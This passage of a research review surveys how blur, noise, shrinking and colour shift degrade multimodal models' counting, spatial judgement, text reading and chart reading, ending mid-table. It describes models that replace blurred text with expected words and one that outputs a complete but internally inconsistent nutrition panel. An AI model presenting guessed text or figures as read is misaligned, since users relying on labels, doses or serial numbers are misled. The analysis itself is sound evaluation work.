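The samples are small: each task has 240 questions spread over six image changes, three of them painting styles, so each score is based on about 40 questions. The scores for the three corruptions fit this estimate, since all are multiples of 2.5%. GPT-4V's fall from 17.5% to zero is therefore a loss of seven correct answers, and a model with a true accuracy of 7% would still get none of 40 right about one time in 20. The noise results for counting are based on differences of one to five answers.

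The way Xu and colleagues chose the questions also exaggerates the drops. They kept questions that three other models answered correctly with the original image and wrongly with the altered one, so the losses will be larger than on a random sample.

Those three models showed the same pattern before this selection. Zoom blur lowered counting accuracy from 10.3% to 3.8% for a version of LLaVA, from 8.8% to 3.3% for Qwen-VL and from 4.8% to 3.0% for InstructBLIP. They kept between 37% and 63% of their counting accuracy, compared with 77% to 92% for object recognition. These scores are consistent with 400 questions per task, a larger sample than the selected one. But the models counted poorly even in the clean photographs, and their losses amount to between 7 and 26 answers out of 400.

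### Newer tests of counting

Arnould and colleagues also tested counting under blur, with models from 2025. They designed these chess scenes to contain one to four pieces and blurred them at five levels. The average error in the table is the mean distance between the model's count and the true one:

| Model | Accuracy, medium blur | Accuracy, high blur | Average error, medium blur | Average error, high blur |
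|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 55% | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76% | 51% | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59% | 25% | 0.54 | 8.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 5.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 26% | 1.59 | 4.58 |

The published results also include low blur, but four of the five low-blur accuracies are identical to scores labeled elsewhere in the paper as counting 1 to 21 pieces, so the step from medium to high blur is a safer comparison. Four models lost 13 to 34 points of accuracy over that step. Maverick's accuracy did not change, but its average error grew about eightfold, so its wrong answers were much further from the true count.

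GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout counted too many pieces as blur increased, whereas the toy calculation assumes that models miss objects and count too few. Arnould and colleagues suggest that blur merges pixels into shapes that look like extra objects. The same two models counted too few playing cards when the cards overlapped in sharp images. Blur may therefore damage counting partly by creating false objects, and Scout's average error of more than eight pieces is hard to explain by missed pieces if the scenes held at most four. The models may also respond to a blurred chessboard by guessing how many pieces a chessboard usually has.

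Low resolution gives a different picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, which is unrelated to R-Bench, took 1,200 questions about large images and shrank each image to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels on the longer side down to 112. They had discarded questions that two strong models could both answer without the image. An extended version, *Res-Bench* (2025), gives results for individual tasks. GPT-4o's were:

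| Task | 112 pixels | 1,344 pixels | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scene understanding | 83.0% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Spatial relations | 36.1% | 41.8% | 86% |
| Counting | 40.2% | 47.9% | 84% |
| Object attributes | 36.6% | 58.5% | 63% |
| Questions about documents | 20.9% | 84.4% | 25% |

GPT-4o's counting accuracy fell by only 7.7 points, or nine of 117 questions, on the smallest images, which have less than 1% of the original pixels. That figure is uncertain, because accuracy rose by 6.8 points between 112 and 224 pixels and then fell by 6.0 at 336. GPT-4o lost much more accuracy on questions about attributes, and most of its accuracy on questions about documents.

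The answer format may explain much of the difference from the earlier results. *Res-Bench*'s counting questions appear, from its scoring rules, to be multiple choice, so a rough estimate can be enough to pick the right number. In the tests by Xu and colleagues and Arnould and colleagues, the model had to produce the exact number. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. If each question had four options, GPT-4o kept 66% of its above-chance accuracy on counting, which is less than the 84% in the table but still more than the 35% for attributes.

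The evidence that counting fails first is therefore moderate for blur when the model must give an exact number, and weak for corruption in general. None of these studies tests 2026 models on both counting and recognition using the same blurred or noisy images. MLLM-IC would be well suited to this comparison, but its summary of results by capability group has no separate score for counting.

### Small objects, crowds and expected numbers

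*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) is the most recent large counting test, with 2,480 questions and more than 20 models. Its robustness testing section covers difficult scenes and misleading questions, not corrupted images. It includes crowded, tiny and partly hidden objects, aerial views, look-alikes such as plastic fruit, and questions about things that are not in the picture. The results show how well current models count when each object provides little visual information, as it also would in a blurred or shrunken image.

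Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, answered 90.7% of basic counting questions correctly, 65.0% when objects were heavily hidden and 60.4% when they were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The older Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.0%, 43.7% and 32.7%. Each group has different pictures, so these gaps don't measure losses from corruption. The results suggest that newer models have improved considerably but still have trouble with objects that cover only a few patches.

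Models score much lower on crowded scenes when the count must be exact. Deng and colleagues generated dense arrangements of symbols on a blank background. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number in 49% of them and came within 5% of it in 79%. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-VL-32B were 3% and 19%. A model that found each of 100 symbols with probability 0.99 would find all of them only 37% of the time, although its count would almost always be close. For estimating the size of a crowd, a score that allows small errors is more informative than exact accuracy.

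When counting an object's parts, models also rely on the number it usually has. *CounterCount* (2026) tested this with counterfactual images, in which an object has an unusual number of parts. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points across 16 models. The blur made the object harder to recognise, so the models were less likely to give its usual number of parts. Blurring the whole image would also obscure the parts, and could have the opposite effect if a model could still recognise an animal, for example, but could no longer see its legs.

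Longer reasoning helps with sharp images. In *HoloCount*, the Qwen3.5 models gained 10.6 to 15.4 points when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning may help less when the image is poor. Arnould and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step tended to make counting under blur less reliable.

### Left, right, above and below

In the results of Xu and colleagues, models lost an average of 9.9 points on spatial relations and kept 80% of their clean-image accuracy, but guessing inflates the retention figure. The spatial questions had only four accepted answers (left, right, above and below), while the other three tasks required free answers. If only accuracy above the 25% chance level counts, retention of the seven-model average falls to 60%, close to the 55% for counting. By this measure, Llama 3.2 kept 48% and CogVLM 94%, while GPT-4V kept none because it fell below chance.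 LLaVA was already close to guessing on clean images, so its small loss is not evidence of robustness.

Other evidence suggests that spatial questions are hard but not unusually sensitive to corruption. Spatial perception had the lowest average accuracy of the five groups in MLLM-IC, but blur hurt DeepSeek-VL's spatial perception less than its recognition of objects and parts. In the chess scenes, GPT-4.1 never gave the correct number of rows between two pieces four or more rows apart, even in sharp images, so corruption could not lower its accuracy on those questions.

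Relations between large objects may also remain visible when lost detail makes the objects hard to name. A model could still tell which of two blurred shapes is on the left if it can work out which shape the question refers to. This would explain why GPT-4o lost only 5.7 points on spatial relations when *Res-Bench* shrank the images to 112 pixels.

Training can help models answer spatial questions more accurately across image sizes. Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 628 spatial-reasoning images, each at all 12 sizes. Accuracy on the group of tasks that includes spatial relations rose from 45.4% to 60.7%, and the reported measure of fluctuation between sizes fell from 0.539 to 0.478. The model also practiced the task itself during training, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from seeing small images. A control model trained on the same questions at full size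 only would separate the two effects.

### When a model declines to answer

GPT-4V scored zero on counting under zoom blur partly because it refused to answer some questions. Xu and colleagues observed that it often refused when the distortion was severe. They do not report how often, so readers cannot tell how many of its 40 answers were refusals and how many were wrong counts. Refusals may also have lowered its spatial score, since 12.5% is half of what guessing would give. Xu and colleagues saw far fewer refusals in the other models, so refusals are less likely to explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's zero.

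Refusing to count the objects in a picture is the right response if even a careful person could not count them, but otherwise it is a failure. CogVLM counted correctly in eight of the 40 pictures with zoom blur, so at least some of them were probably still readable. People's answers to the same pictures would help show which refusals were failures.

GPT-4o answered only five of the 40 questions correctly under zoom blur. At that accuracy, if a correct count earns one point and a refusal earns none, answering scores better on average than refusing only if a wrong count loses less than one seventh of a point. For someone checking stock from a blurred photograph, a request for a new picture would usually be more useful than the model's count.

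Accuracy alone hides this difference because it scores a refusal and a wrong number the same. *HoloCount* asks for a single integer and marks any reply without a number as wrong. That suits clear pictures, but on corrupted ones it would reward a guess over a statement that the image is unreadable. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately would show whether a model moved from wrong counts to refusals as blur increased or kept inventing numbers.

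## Text in photographs and video

One misread digit makes a phone number useless, just as one missed object makes a count wrong, so small losses of detail do more harm as the text gets longer. But text is far more predictable than a group of objects. A model that recognizes "Nutrition" on a food packet can predict that the next word is "Facts" without seeing it. This can hide the effect of corruption, but it also produces convincing mistakes when the prediction is wrong.

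### Strokes, pixels and patches

Letters differ in thin strokes and small gaps. On a standard eye chart, a capital E has three horizontal strokes and two gaps, each one fifth of the letter's height. The E therefore needs at least five rows of pixels, one for each stroke and gap. If software shrinks it below that height, each row mixes dark stroke with light background, and the letter begins to look like a grey block.

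Blur mixes strokes and gaps in a similar way. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a width, σ, sets how far the average reaches. If strokes and gaps repeat every p pixels, the share of their contrast that survives is about

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels leaves 29% of the contrast between the bars and gaps of an E 20 pixels tall, where the bars repeat every 8 pixels. It leaves less than 1% in an E 10 pixels tall, where they repeat every 4 pixels. The same blur would hardly change the outline of a car in the same photograph.

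Patches add a second limit because one patch can hold several small letters. Qwen3-VL's encoder, for example, uses patches 16 pixels wide. Current models can still read such letters when the text is clean. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on random five-character codes on plain grey images. On images 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read half the codes when the letters were 6 pixels tall or less.

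Crowding several letters into a patch reduces accuracy. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) showed this by rendering short passages with letters about 6 pixels tall and then enlarging the images, so that each letter covered more of the patch grid but gained no detail. As letter height rose from 9 to 15 pixels, the share of questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the answer rose from 49% to 86%. A model may therefore fail to read small text even when the pixels contain the necessary information.

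Some models were also better at transcribing an answer from an image than at using it to answer a question. At 15 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 64% of the questions correctly from the image, but 79% when it received its own transcript instead. Its accuracy from the image did not reach that level until 24 pixels, when it was 81%. Most of the wrong answers named something else from the same passage, so the model had confused words it could read. The gap between image and transcript was only 3.6 points for GPT-6.1, and Gemini 4 had none.

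### Shrinking before the model sees the image

Online services often shrink large photographs before the model processes them, which is itself a form of resampling. Vohra and Xu printed the same codes on larger and larger images to measure the effect. The table gives the letter height, in pixels of the original image, at which each model read half the codes:

| Model and setting | 1,024-pixel image | 4,096-pixel image | 8,000-pixel image |
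|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, native | 4.2 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, native | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Claude's service shrinks the largest image to slightly more than a quarter of its width, so a 14.4-pixel letter is about 4 pixels tall when Haiku receives it. A second Claude setting, which keeps fewer pixels, supports shrinking as an explanation for why larger images need larger letters. Based on shrinking alone, this setting should raise the letter height needed on the largest image by a factor of 1.74, and the measured factors were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. Shrinking does not fully explain the effect, because Qwen3.8-27B received the 4,096-pixel image at full size and still needed larger letters than on the small one. OpenAI's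 default setting keeps images at full size but rejects the very largest.

Sending the photograph in pieces recovers much of the lost detail. Vohra and Xu tested models on 601 questions about small objects in real photographs, and splitting each photograph into up to nine tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. These questions were not mainly about text, but tiling should help with small print for the same reason, though it cannot restore strokes lost to lens blur when the photograph was taken.

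### Guessing the missing letters

As a simplification, a model choosing the next word multiplies how well each candidate fits the visible letters by how likely it is in that setting. Suppose a zoo sign contains the misprint "ieopard". If the misprint fits the letters 1,000 times better than "leopard" does, but "leopard" is 100 times more likely in that setting, the model copies the misprint. If blur reduces the first ratio from 1,000 to 5, "leopard" scores 20 times higher than the misprint, and the model gives a plausible answer that doesn't match the sign.

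*When VLMs Trust Context* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models on 781 generated scenes containing misspelt words, such as "ieopard". Each scene suggested the normal spelling, and a red box marked the text to be read. On clear images, the models copied the misspelling correctly 67.6% of the time on average and wrote the normal word 26.4% of the time. Moderate blur on the text lowered correct readings by 12.6 points, to 54.9%, and raised normal spellings by 10.6 points, to 37.0%. Other errors rose by two points, so most of the added mistakes were normal spellings, which would look correct to someone who could not see the image.

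Four of the models also read text with weaker and stronger blur. The table shows how often they replaced the misspelling with the expected word:

| Model | Clear | Mild blur | Moderate blur | Strong blur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 10.5% | 18.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 30.1% | 45.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4% | 47.3% | 51.5% | 59.7% |

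Gemini 3.5 Flash seldom gave the expected word instead of the one shown when the text was clear, but it did so in more than half of the strongly blurred pictures. Cheng and colleagues did not fully check whether people could still read the blurred words. If the words were illegible, the expected word was a sensible guess, although a model should ideally mark it as a guess.

Much of the tendency to substitute the expected word comes from the surroundings. When Cheng and colleagues covered everything outside the red box with grey, GPT-5.2's replacement rate under moderate blur fell from 45.3% to 20.9%, and its correct readings rose from 50.2% to 68.3%. The model's familiarity with normal spelling probably contributes to the remaining replacements. On clear images, the replacement rate rose with word length, from 14% for words of four or five letters to 45% for words of ten or more, perhaps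 because the remaining letters of a long word leave fewer alternatives.

These scenes were designed to mislead, so the rates do not apply to ordinary photographs, where the printed word is usually the expected one. A model that guesses words from context therefore looks robust on ordinary photographs. Guessing becomes dangerous when the text contains a name, a serial number or a dose that the model cannot predict from context.

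Extra reasoning can make the problem worse. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B replaced 19.5% of the misspellings, while the Thinking version, which reasons in writing before it answers, replaced 37.9%. In one case, the Thinking version wrote out the printed "uher" in its reasoning, questioned it and answered "usher". The 32B model showed a similar increase, but the 235B model showed none.

With random codes, a model has no expected word to guess. When the letters in Vohra and Xu's exam were less than half the readable height, no model read any code correctly, and the models rarely claimed that they had. The instructions probably also reduced false claims, because Vohra and Xu asked each model to state whether it could read the code, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked only for the text.

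### Filming while walking backwards

Real footage combines small letters with movement, glare, compression and awkward angles. For *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) recruited 244 people to record everyday objects with at least ten words on them, such as food packets, books and signs. In each video, the participant started close to the object and walked backwards for about eight seconds, so the text gradually became harder to read. Tang and Shin filtered the 1,699 videos down to 1,413 and took frames at up to six points in each. The median text height fell from 28.0 pixels in the first frame to 10.9 in the last.

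The resulting benchmark, BSTRB, has 8,398 video frames, each cropped to the object. Models receive a single frame, so they cannot combine information from across a video. GPT-5 transcribed the clear opening frames, and people checked the transcripts for the test videos, correcting a fifth of the video labels they reviewed. The same transcript was used as the correct answer for every later frame. This gives reliable answers for text that nobody could label from the blurred frame alone, but a model can also be marked correct for guessing words that are no longer visible.

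Tang and Shin score the transcripts by word overlap, ignoring word order. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that match the correct transcript, and recall, R, is the share of the correct words that the model produced. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a label has 80 words and a model writes 60, of which 48 match, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.69.

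Tang and Shin tested 20 models through online interfaces, including several open-weight ones, as well as the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. They also trained both Qwen models on 6,734 BSTRB frames to produce Hawkeye 4B and 8B, first training them to reproduce the transcripts and then rewarding them for higher F1. The test included no Anthropic models because they decline to reproduce the long passages of copyrighted books it contains.

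On the full test of 1,331 video frames and 241 photographs, the best models scored almost the same. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.731, Hawkeye 8B 0.730, GPT-6 Astra 0.719 and Kimi K2.6 0.718, and the differences between Hawkeye and the others were not statistically significant. But in video frames with a mean text height of 20 pixels or less, Hawkeye 8B beat the other three by 3.7 to 6.0 points. On these frames, it scored 9.9 points higher than its base model, and Hawkeye 4B scored 14.2 points higher than its own. On the photographs, which came from an earlier pilot and were not used in training, Hawkeye 8B scored 0.655, against 0.773 for GPT-6 Astra.

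Training may not account for the whole gain, because Tang and Shin enlarged Hawkeye's images up to threefold but not the base models'. Shi's results suggest that enlargement alone can help a Qwen3-VL model read small letters, so a fair test of the training would enlarge the base models' images too. Tang and Shin did use identical inputs to compare the models' attention. On small text, the base models concentrated on the largest print, while Hawkeye attended more to the fine print. Some words the base models missed may therefore have been readable.

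### Twenty pixels in real footage, five on a clean page

In the video frames, accuracy began to fall when the mean text height dropped to about 20 pixels. Tang and Shin also tested the models on 50 computer-generated pages laid out like eye charts. Most of the models read at least 90% of the characters on these pages correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels, close to the five rows of pixels needed to draw a capital E. The limit was slightly higher for older models, at 6.3 pixels for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, Hawkeye 4B read 48% of the characters, compared with 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 11% for GPT-5.

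The fourfold difference between 20 and 5 pixels probably reflects more than image quality. A food packet with an average text height of 20 pixels can have a large brand name and much smaller ingredients, so some of its words may already be near the lower threshold. The thresholds are also defined differently, since 20 pixels is where word overlap starts to decline in real footage, while 5 pixels is where character accuracy drops below 90% on a clean page. In addition, Tang and Shin measured text height only in the first frame and estimated it in later frames from the apparent size of the object. Twenty pixels is therefore a useful warning level for a photograph of a packet or sign, but individual words can be unreadable above it or readable below it.

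The types of error also changed with text height. The table gives the share of words in each model's output that were absent from the correct transcript, leaving out empty outputs and those in which the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The last column shows how often such loops occurred. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the three online models with the fewest unsupported words on small text:

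| Model | Unsupported words, above 20 pixels | Unsupported words, 20 pixels or less | Loops, 20 pixels or less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.9% | 26.5% | 14.3% |
| Hawkeye 4B | 12.6% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7% | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| Hawkeye 8B | 10.8% | 24.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| o3 | 8.1% | 11.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 15.8% | 0% |

Hawkeye reads more words correctly than its base models and gets stuck less often, but about a quarter of the words it outputs for small text have no support in the transcript. GPT-5 has far fewer unsupported words, partly because it returned nothing for 14.5% of these frames, as the instructions told models to do if they could not read any text. Like the exact counting scores, F1 gives no credit for declining, so the ranking favours models that guess.

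A transcript from a pair of smart glasses shows how convincing the errors can be. The image was a nutrition panel of only 212 by 384 pixels. Qwen3-VL-4B transcribed only the heading and the calories, while Hawkeye 4B produced the whole panel, with every nutrient in its usual place. But Hawkeye listed 35 grams of carbohydrate, 6 of protein and 4 of fat in a dry serving of 20 grams. Unless the panel counts ingredients added during cooking, at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Someone who needs to count carbohydrates might be safer with the shorter transcript.

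All these scores come from a single pass, in which the model sees the image once and cannot zoom in or crop it. Tang and Shin chose this limit because they want smart glasses to start reading text aloud in less than a second. They note that proprietary models improve substantially when they can inspect parts of the image while reasoning, but that this takes one to seven minutes per image. They do not give scores for this slower method, so Hawkeye's lead on small text applies only to fast reading. Someone who photographs a medicine label and can wait a few minutes may get a better result from a proprietary model.

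### Text and general scenes under the same corruptions

BSTRB tests only reading and has no matching set of general questions. In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) applied 19 corruptions at five severities to TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, such as the year on a calendar, and GQA, which asks about objects and scenes. They tested only LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

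Its clean accuracy was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. The table gives approximate accuracy at the highest severity, with the points lost from these clean scores in brackets:

| Corruption | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zoom blur | 45% (12.5) | 51% (11.5) |
| Pixelation | 45% (12.5) | 45% (17.5) |
| Elastic warping | 51.6% (5.9) | 49.3% (13.2) |
| Changed contrast | 51.6% (5.9) | 52.7% (9.8) |
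| Impulse noise | 53% (4.5) | 50% (12.5) |
| Speckle noise | 54% (3.5) | 54% (8.5) |

Usama and colleagues conclude that blur and snow especially harm reading, while frost and impulse noise especially harm answers to questions about objects. In their table, zoom blur and pixelation harmed text reading the most, as expected from the loss of fine strokes. But GQA lost more points than TextVQA under every listed corruption except zoom blur, which does not support the idea that reading always fails first.

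The comparison between TextVQA and GQA depends heavily on whether drops are measured from the clean score or from the score at the mildest severity. The mildest change in contrast left TextVQA at 57.4%, almost its clean score, but lowered GQA to 59%, 3.5 points below its clean score. The two tasks look about equally robust when measured from the mildest severity to the strongest. Over that range, contrast changes lowered TextVQA by 5.8 points and GQA by 6.3, and pixelation lowered both by about six.

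The TextVQA scores may also depend on text extracted by other software. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) reports that the original LLaVA-1.5 result on TextVQA came from prompts that included text extracted by a separate recognition system. With such prompts, LLaVA-1.5 scored 59.8%. Usama and colleagues report a similar score on clean images but do not specify whether their prompts included such text. If they included text extracted from the clean images, the model could have answered some questions without reading the corrupted ones, which would make its reading appear much more robust than it was.

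The effect of glass blur is also hard to interpret because Usama and colleagues contradict themselves about it. Their detailed results describe it as the mildest blur for TextVQA, with 56% accuracy at the highest severity, but their overall summary lists it among the most damaging. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much glass blur affects the reading of text.

### Separate text recognisers

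A developer can use optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract text and pass it to a language model, instead of having a multimodal model read the image. Ordinary OCR software works well on sharp images but poorly on degraded ones. On the sharp first frames of BSTRB, Google Vision scored 0.822 and Hawkeye 4B scored 0.892. Across all the video frames, two other OCR programs, EasyOCR and Tesseract, scored 0.296 and 0.162, while Hawkeye 4B scored 0.728.

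Training the recogniser on blurred text may change this picture. Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, compared two OCR pipelines with Qwen2-VL, which answered directly from the image. In each pipeline, one program located the text, another transcribed it, and a small Qwen2-VL model used the transcript to answer the question. The test had 7,000 questions about 4,013 images, all with the same strong Gaussian blur (σ = 5):

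| System | Before training on blur | After training on blur |
|---|---:|---:|
| SA-DBNet and TrOCR pipeline | 28.0% | 57.5% |
| PaddleOCR pipeline | 32.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, directly from the image | 38.0% | not tested |

Both pipelines beat the direct approach only after training on blurred text. Vatsi and colleagues did not give Qwen2-VL this training, so their results show the value of the training more clearly than the value of a separate recogniser. Hawkeye's gains suggest that a multimodal model could benefit from the same training. The test also has no scores on clean images for comparison.

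The 57.5% result needs particular caution because it conflicts with another figure for the same pipeline. Vatsi and colleagues also report an average similarity score of 0.54. An exact match scores 1 and no answer scores below 0, so the average cannot be lower than the share of exact matches. Four of the five accuracies are also exact multiples of half a percentage point, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with 7,000 questions. Some of the figures may come from a smaller sample or use a different definition of a match.

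Vatsi and colleagues also found that the pipeline with more wrong characters answered more questions correctly. Its recogniser had a character error rate of 0.46, compared with 0.42 for PaddleOCR. The doubtful scores weaken this evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A character error rate counts a wrong letter in a shop's slogan the same as a wrong digit in its phone number, but only the wrong digit matters to someone who wants to call the shop.

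## Documents, charts and tables

Predictable wording helps a model guess a blurred word in a document, but charts have much less of it. A bar's height may be the only indication of its value, so a model that misreads the height has no other information to correct the mistake. Corruption should therefore reduce accuracy more on charts than on documents.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested models with OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions that require reading something in an image and then reasoning about it. The text set has 482 questions about documents, receipts, signs, advertisements, screenshots, handwriting and maths problems rendered as images. The structured set has 330 questions: 150 about charts, 100 about tables and 80 about geometry diagrams. Eighteen systems answered the questions on clean images and under five corruptions (glass blur, motion blur,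 elastic warping, colour shift and snow), each at three severities. The standard prompt was an instruction to give only the answer.

### Choosing five corruptions from 18

Cheng and colleagues chose the five corruptions in a pilot with six models and 100 questions. They wanted corruptions that lowered accuracy, affected the models differently and had a usable severity scale. They tested 18 candidates at four strengths, adjusted so that every candidate changed the images by a similar amount according to LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference. For each candidate they calculated the average share of clean accuracy lost, the average difference in retention between pairs of models, and how consistently accuracy fell as the corruption grew stronger.

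Pixelation reduced accuracy the most, by an average of 46% relative to clean images. Glass blur reduced it by 45%, elastic warping by 31%, motion blur by 29%, colour shift by 23% and snow by 22%. Fog, frost, moiré patterns and changes in brightness or contrast each lowered it by less than 6%. The final five corruptions are therefore harsher than a typical mix of the 18.

Cheng and colleagues excluded pixelation because they judged that it made characters unrecognisable at moderate strength and the task effectively unsolvable. Their own results cast doubt on this. Glass blur was almost as damaging, yet they kept it, and pixelation separated the models better than glass blur did, so some models must have handled it. In a later experiment with GPT-5.1 on the text set, the published figures imply that medium pixelation alone lowered the score by only about 2.7 points, less than snow (3.9) or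 colour shift (4.6).

Omitting pixelation matters because it is common, for example when someone enlarges a thumbnail or a low-resolution screenshot. One of OCR-Robust's main scores also depends only on the most harmful corruption, so leaving out a strong candidate can make every system look more robust than it is.

Colour shift was only narrowly selected as one of the benchmark's five corruptions. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the pilot questions, elastic warping was selected 98% of the time and colour shift 44%. Another sample of questions could easily have produced a benchmark without colour shift, which turned out to be one of the main causes of the gap between documents and charts.

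### A small gap on average, a large one in the worst case

OCR-Robust measures average retention over the 15 combinations of corruption and severity:

average retention = mean of min(corrupted accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

The cap at 1 prevents a chance gain under one corruption from offsetting a loss under another. The second score is worst-case retention, the lowest of the 15 accuracies divided by clean accuracy. A third score, the Corruption Robustness Index, is the cube root of clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention. Clean accuracy raises the index, so a higher index does not necessarily mean that a model lost less.

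Cheng and colleagues report a mean worst-case retention of 0.826 on the text set and 0.676 on the structured set. Their 18 published rows average 0.828 and 0.685, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusion. The table gives means calculated from those rows:

| Mean of 18 systems | Text set | Structured set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Average retention | 94% | 91% |
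| Worst-case retention | 83% | 69% |
| Points lost in the worst setting | 10.6 | 18.0 |

Average retention differs by only three points between the structured and text sets, and four of the 18 systems kept more of their accuracy on the structured set. In the worst case, 17 of the 18 kept less on the structured set. The models therefore handled charts, tables and diagrams nearly as well as documents under most corruptions, but much worse under the most harmful ones. Under the strongest colour shift, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the structured set.

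Chance lowers the worst of 15 scores more on a set of 330 questions than on one of 482, which could explain about one point of the 7.4-point difference in the last row. Image size is harder to rule out because Cheng and colleagues set the corruption strengths in pixels, so a five-pixel shift does more harm to a small chart than to a large scan of a page. They also don't report separate scores for charts, tables and geometry, so the gap may not apply equally to all three.

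### Thin lines, exact positions and colour

OCR-Robust's colour shift moves each of an image's red, green and blue layers by 3, 4 or 5 pixels in a random direction. A thin black line on a white background can split into separate cyan, magenta and yellow lines, and the digits on an axis overlap with coloured copies of themselves. Cheng and colleagues classify the shift as a colour corruption, but it is also a spatial distortion because it moves pixels.

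Small displacements matter when a model reads a value from its position. If a chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels, a five-pixel error changes the reading by 1.25. ChartQA, the dataset that supplied OCR-Robust's charts, normally accepts numbers within 5% of the correct value, so this error would be harmless for a bar at 80 but would make the answer wrong for a bar at 20.

Losing the colours that distinguish a chart's lines probably explains little of the damage here. In *CHAOS*, Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that only 2% of ChartQA's questions required accurate colour information. Displaced lines and labels are a more likely cause. Colour can still be decisive in charts with many overlapping lines. In a study that Moured and colleagues ran with 42 people, three quarters could not answer a question about tourist arrivals in Botswana after fading made the green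 and purple lines hard to tell apart.

The clearest evidence that charts lack redundancy comes from covering small parts of them. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) hid up to 7% of each chart, choosing areas with text, such as axis labels and legends, and areas that a vision model attended to most. Accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Covering a similar area without regard to its content lowered accuracy by an average of 4, 6 and 3 points, respectively.

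### Do other chart studies agree?

CHAOS applies ten corruptions to ChartQA, including defocus, motion blur, warping, spreading ink, fading and speckle. Moured and colleagues based the three difficulty levels on their human study. Participants began with a heavily corrupted chart and moved to milder versions until they could read it. "Easy" is the strongest version by which at least 90% had answered correctly, "middle" is the level at which the most people first succeeded, and "hard" is the strongest version that anyone answered correctly. The table shows the results for four of the 13 models:

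| Model | Clean | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8% | 85.5% | 75.2% | 49.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 85.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 45.5% |
| ChartMoE | 84.5% | 78.5% | 63.4% | 38.9% |

These results match OCR-Robust's finding that models read mildly corrupted charts well and badly corrupted ones poorly. They cannot confirm that charts are more fragile than documents, because CHAOS has no documents.

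Speckle, which CHAOS adds as dark and light blobs, was generally the most harmful corruption, and fading was the least. At the middle level, speckle lowered InternVL2's accuracy from 85.1% to 43.6%, while fading lowered it only to 82.6%. Fading may look too harmless because of the human study that Moured and colleagues used to set the levels. The study tested each corruption with only one chart and one question, and the fading question happened to depend on colour. If people failed it at strengths that would leave most other charts readable, the levels for fading would be too low.

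They also conclude that models specialised in charts are less robust than general ones, but the evidence is uneven. For three of the five specialised models, the clean accuracy in the detailed results is well below the figure used to calculate the drop. ChartAssistant's is 56.6% in the detailed results but 79.9% in the calculation, so its reported 31.6-point drop at the easy level could be about 8 points. ChartMoE's clean scores match, and it lost about as much accuracy as the general-purpose InternVL2.

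The study's own robustness score adds to the confusion. For clean accuracy C and corrupted accuracy A, it averages this quantity over the difficulty levels:

1 − (1 − A) / ((A / C)² + 1 / C)

Accuracy at each corruption level is a safer guide than the score, which Moured and colleagues describe as 1 for a model that loses nothing and 0 for complete failure. A model with 80% accuracy on both clean and corrupted charts scores only 0.91. If its corrupted accuracy fell to zero, it would score 0.20, while a model that fell to zero from 60% would score 0.40.

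Shin and colleagues tested harder questions, in which a model has to find the one false statement about a chart. They wrote one question for each of 100 charts and applied ten corruptions at two strengths. The table gives correct answers out of 100 at the higher strength:

| Corruption | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
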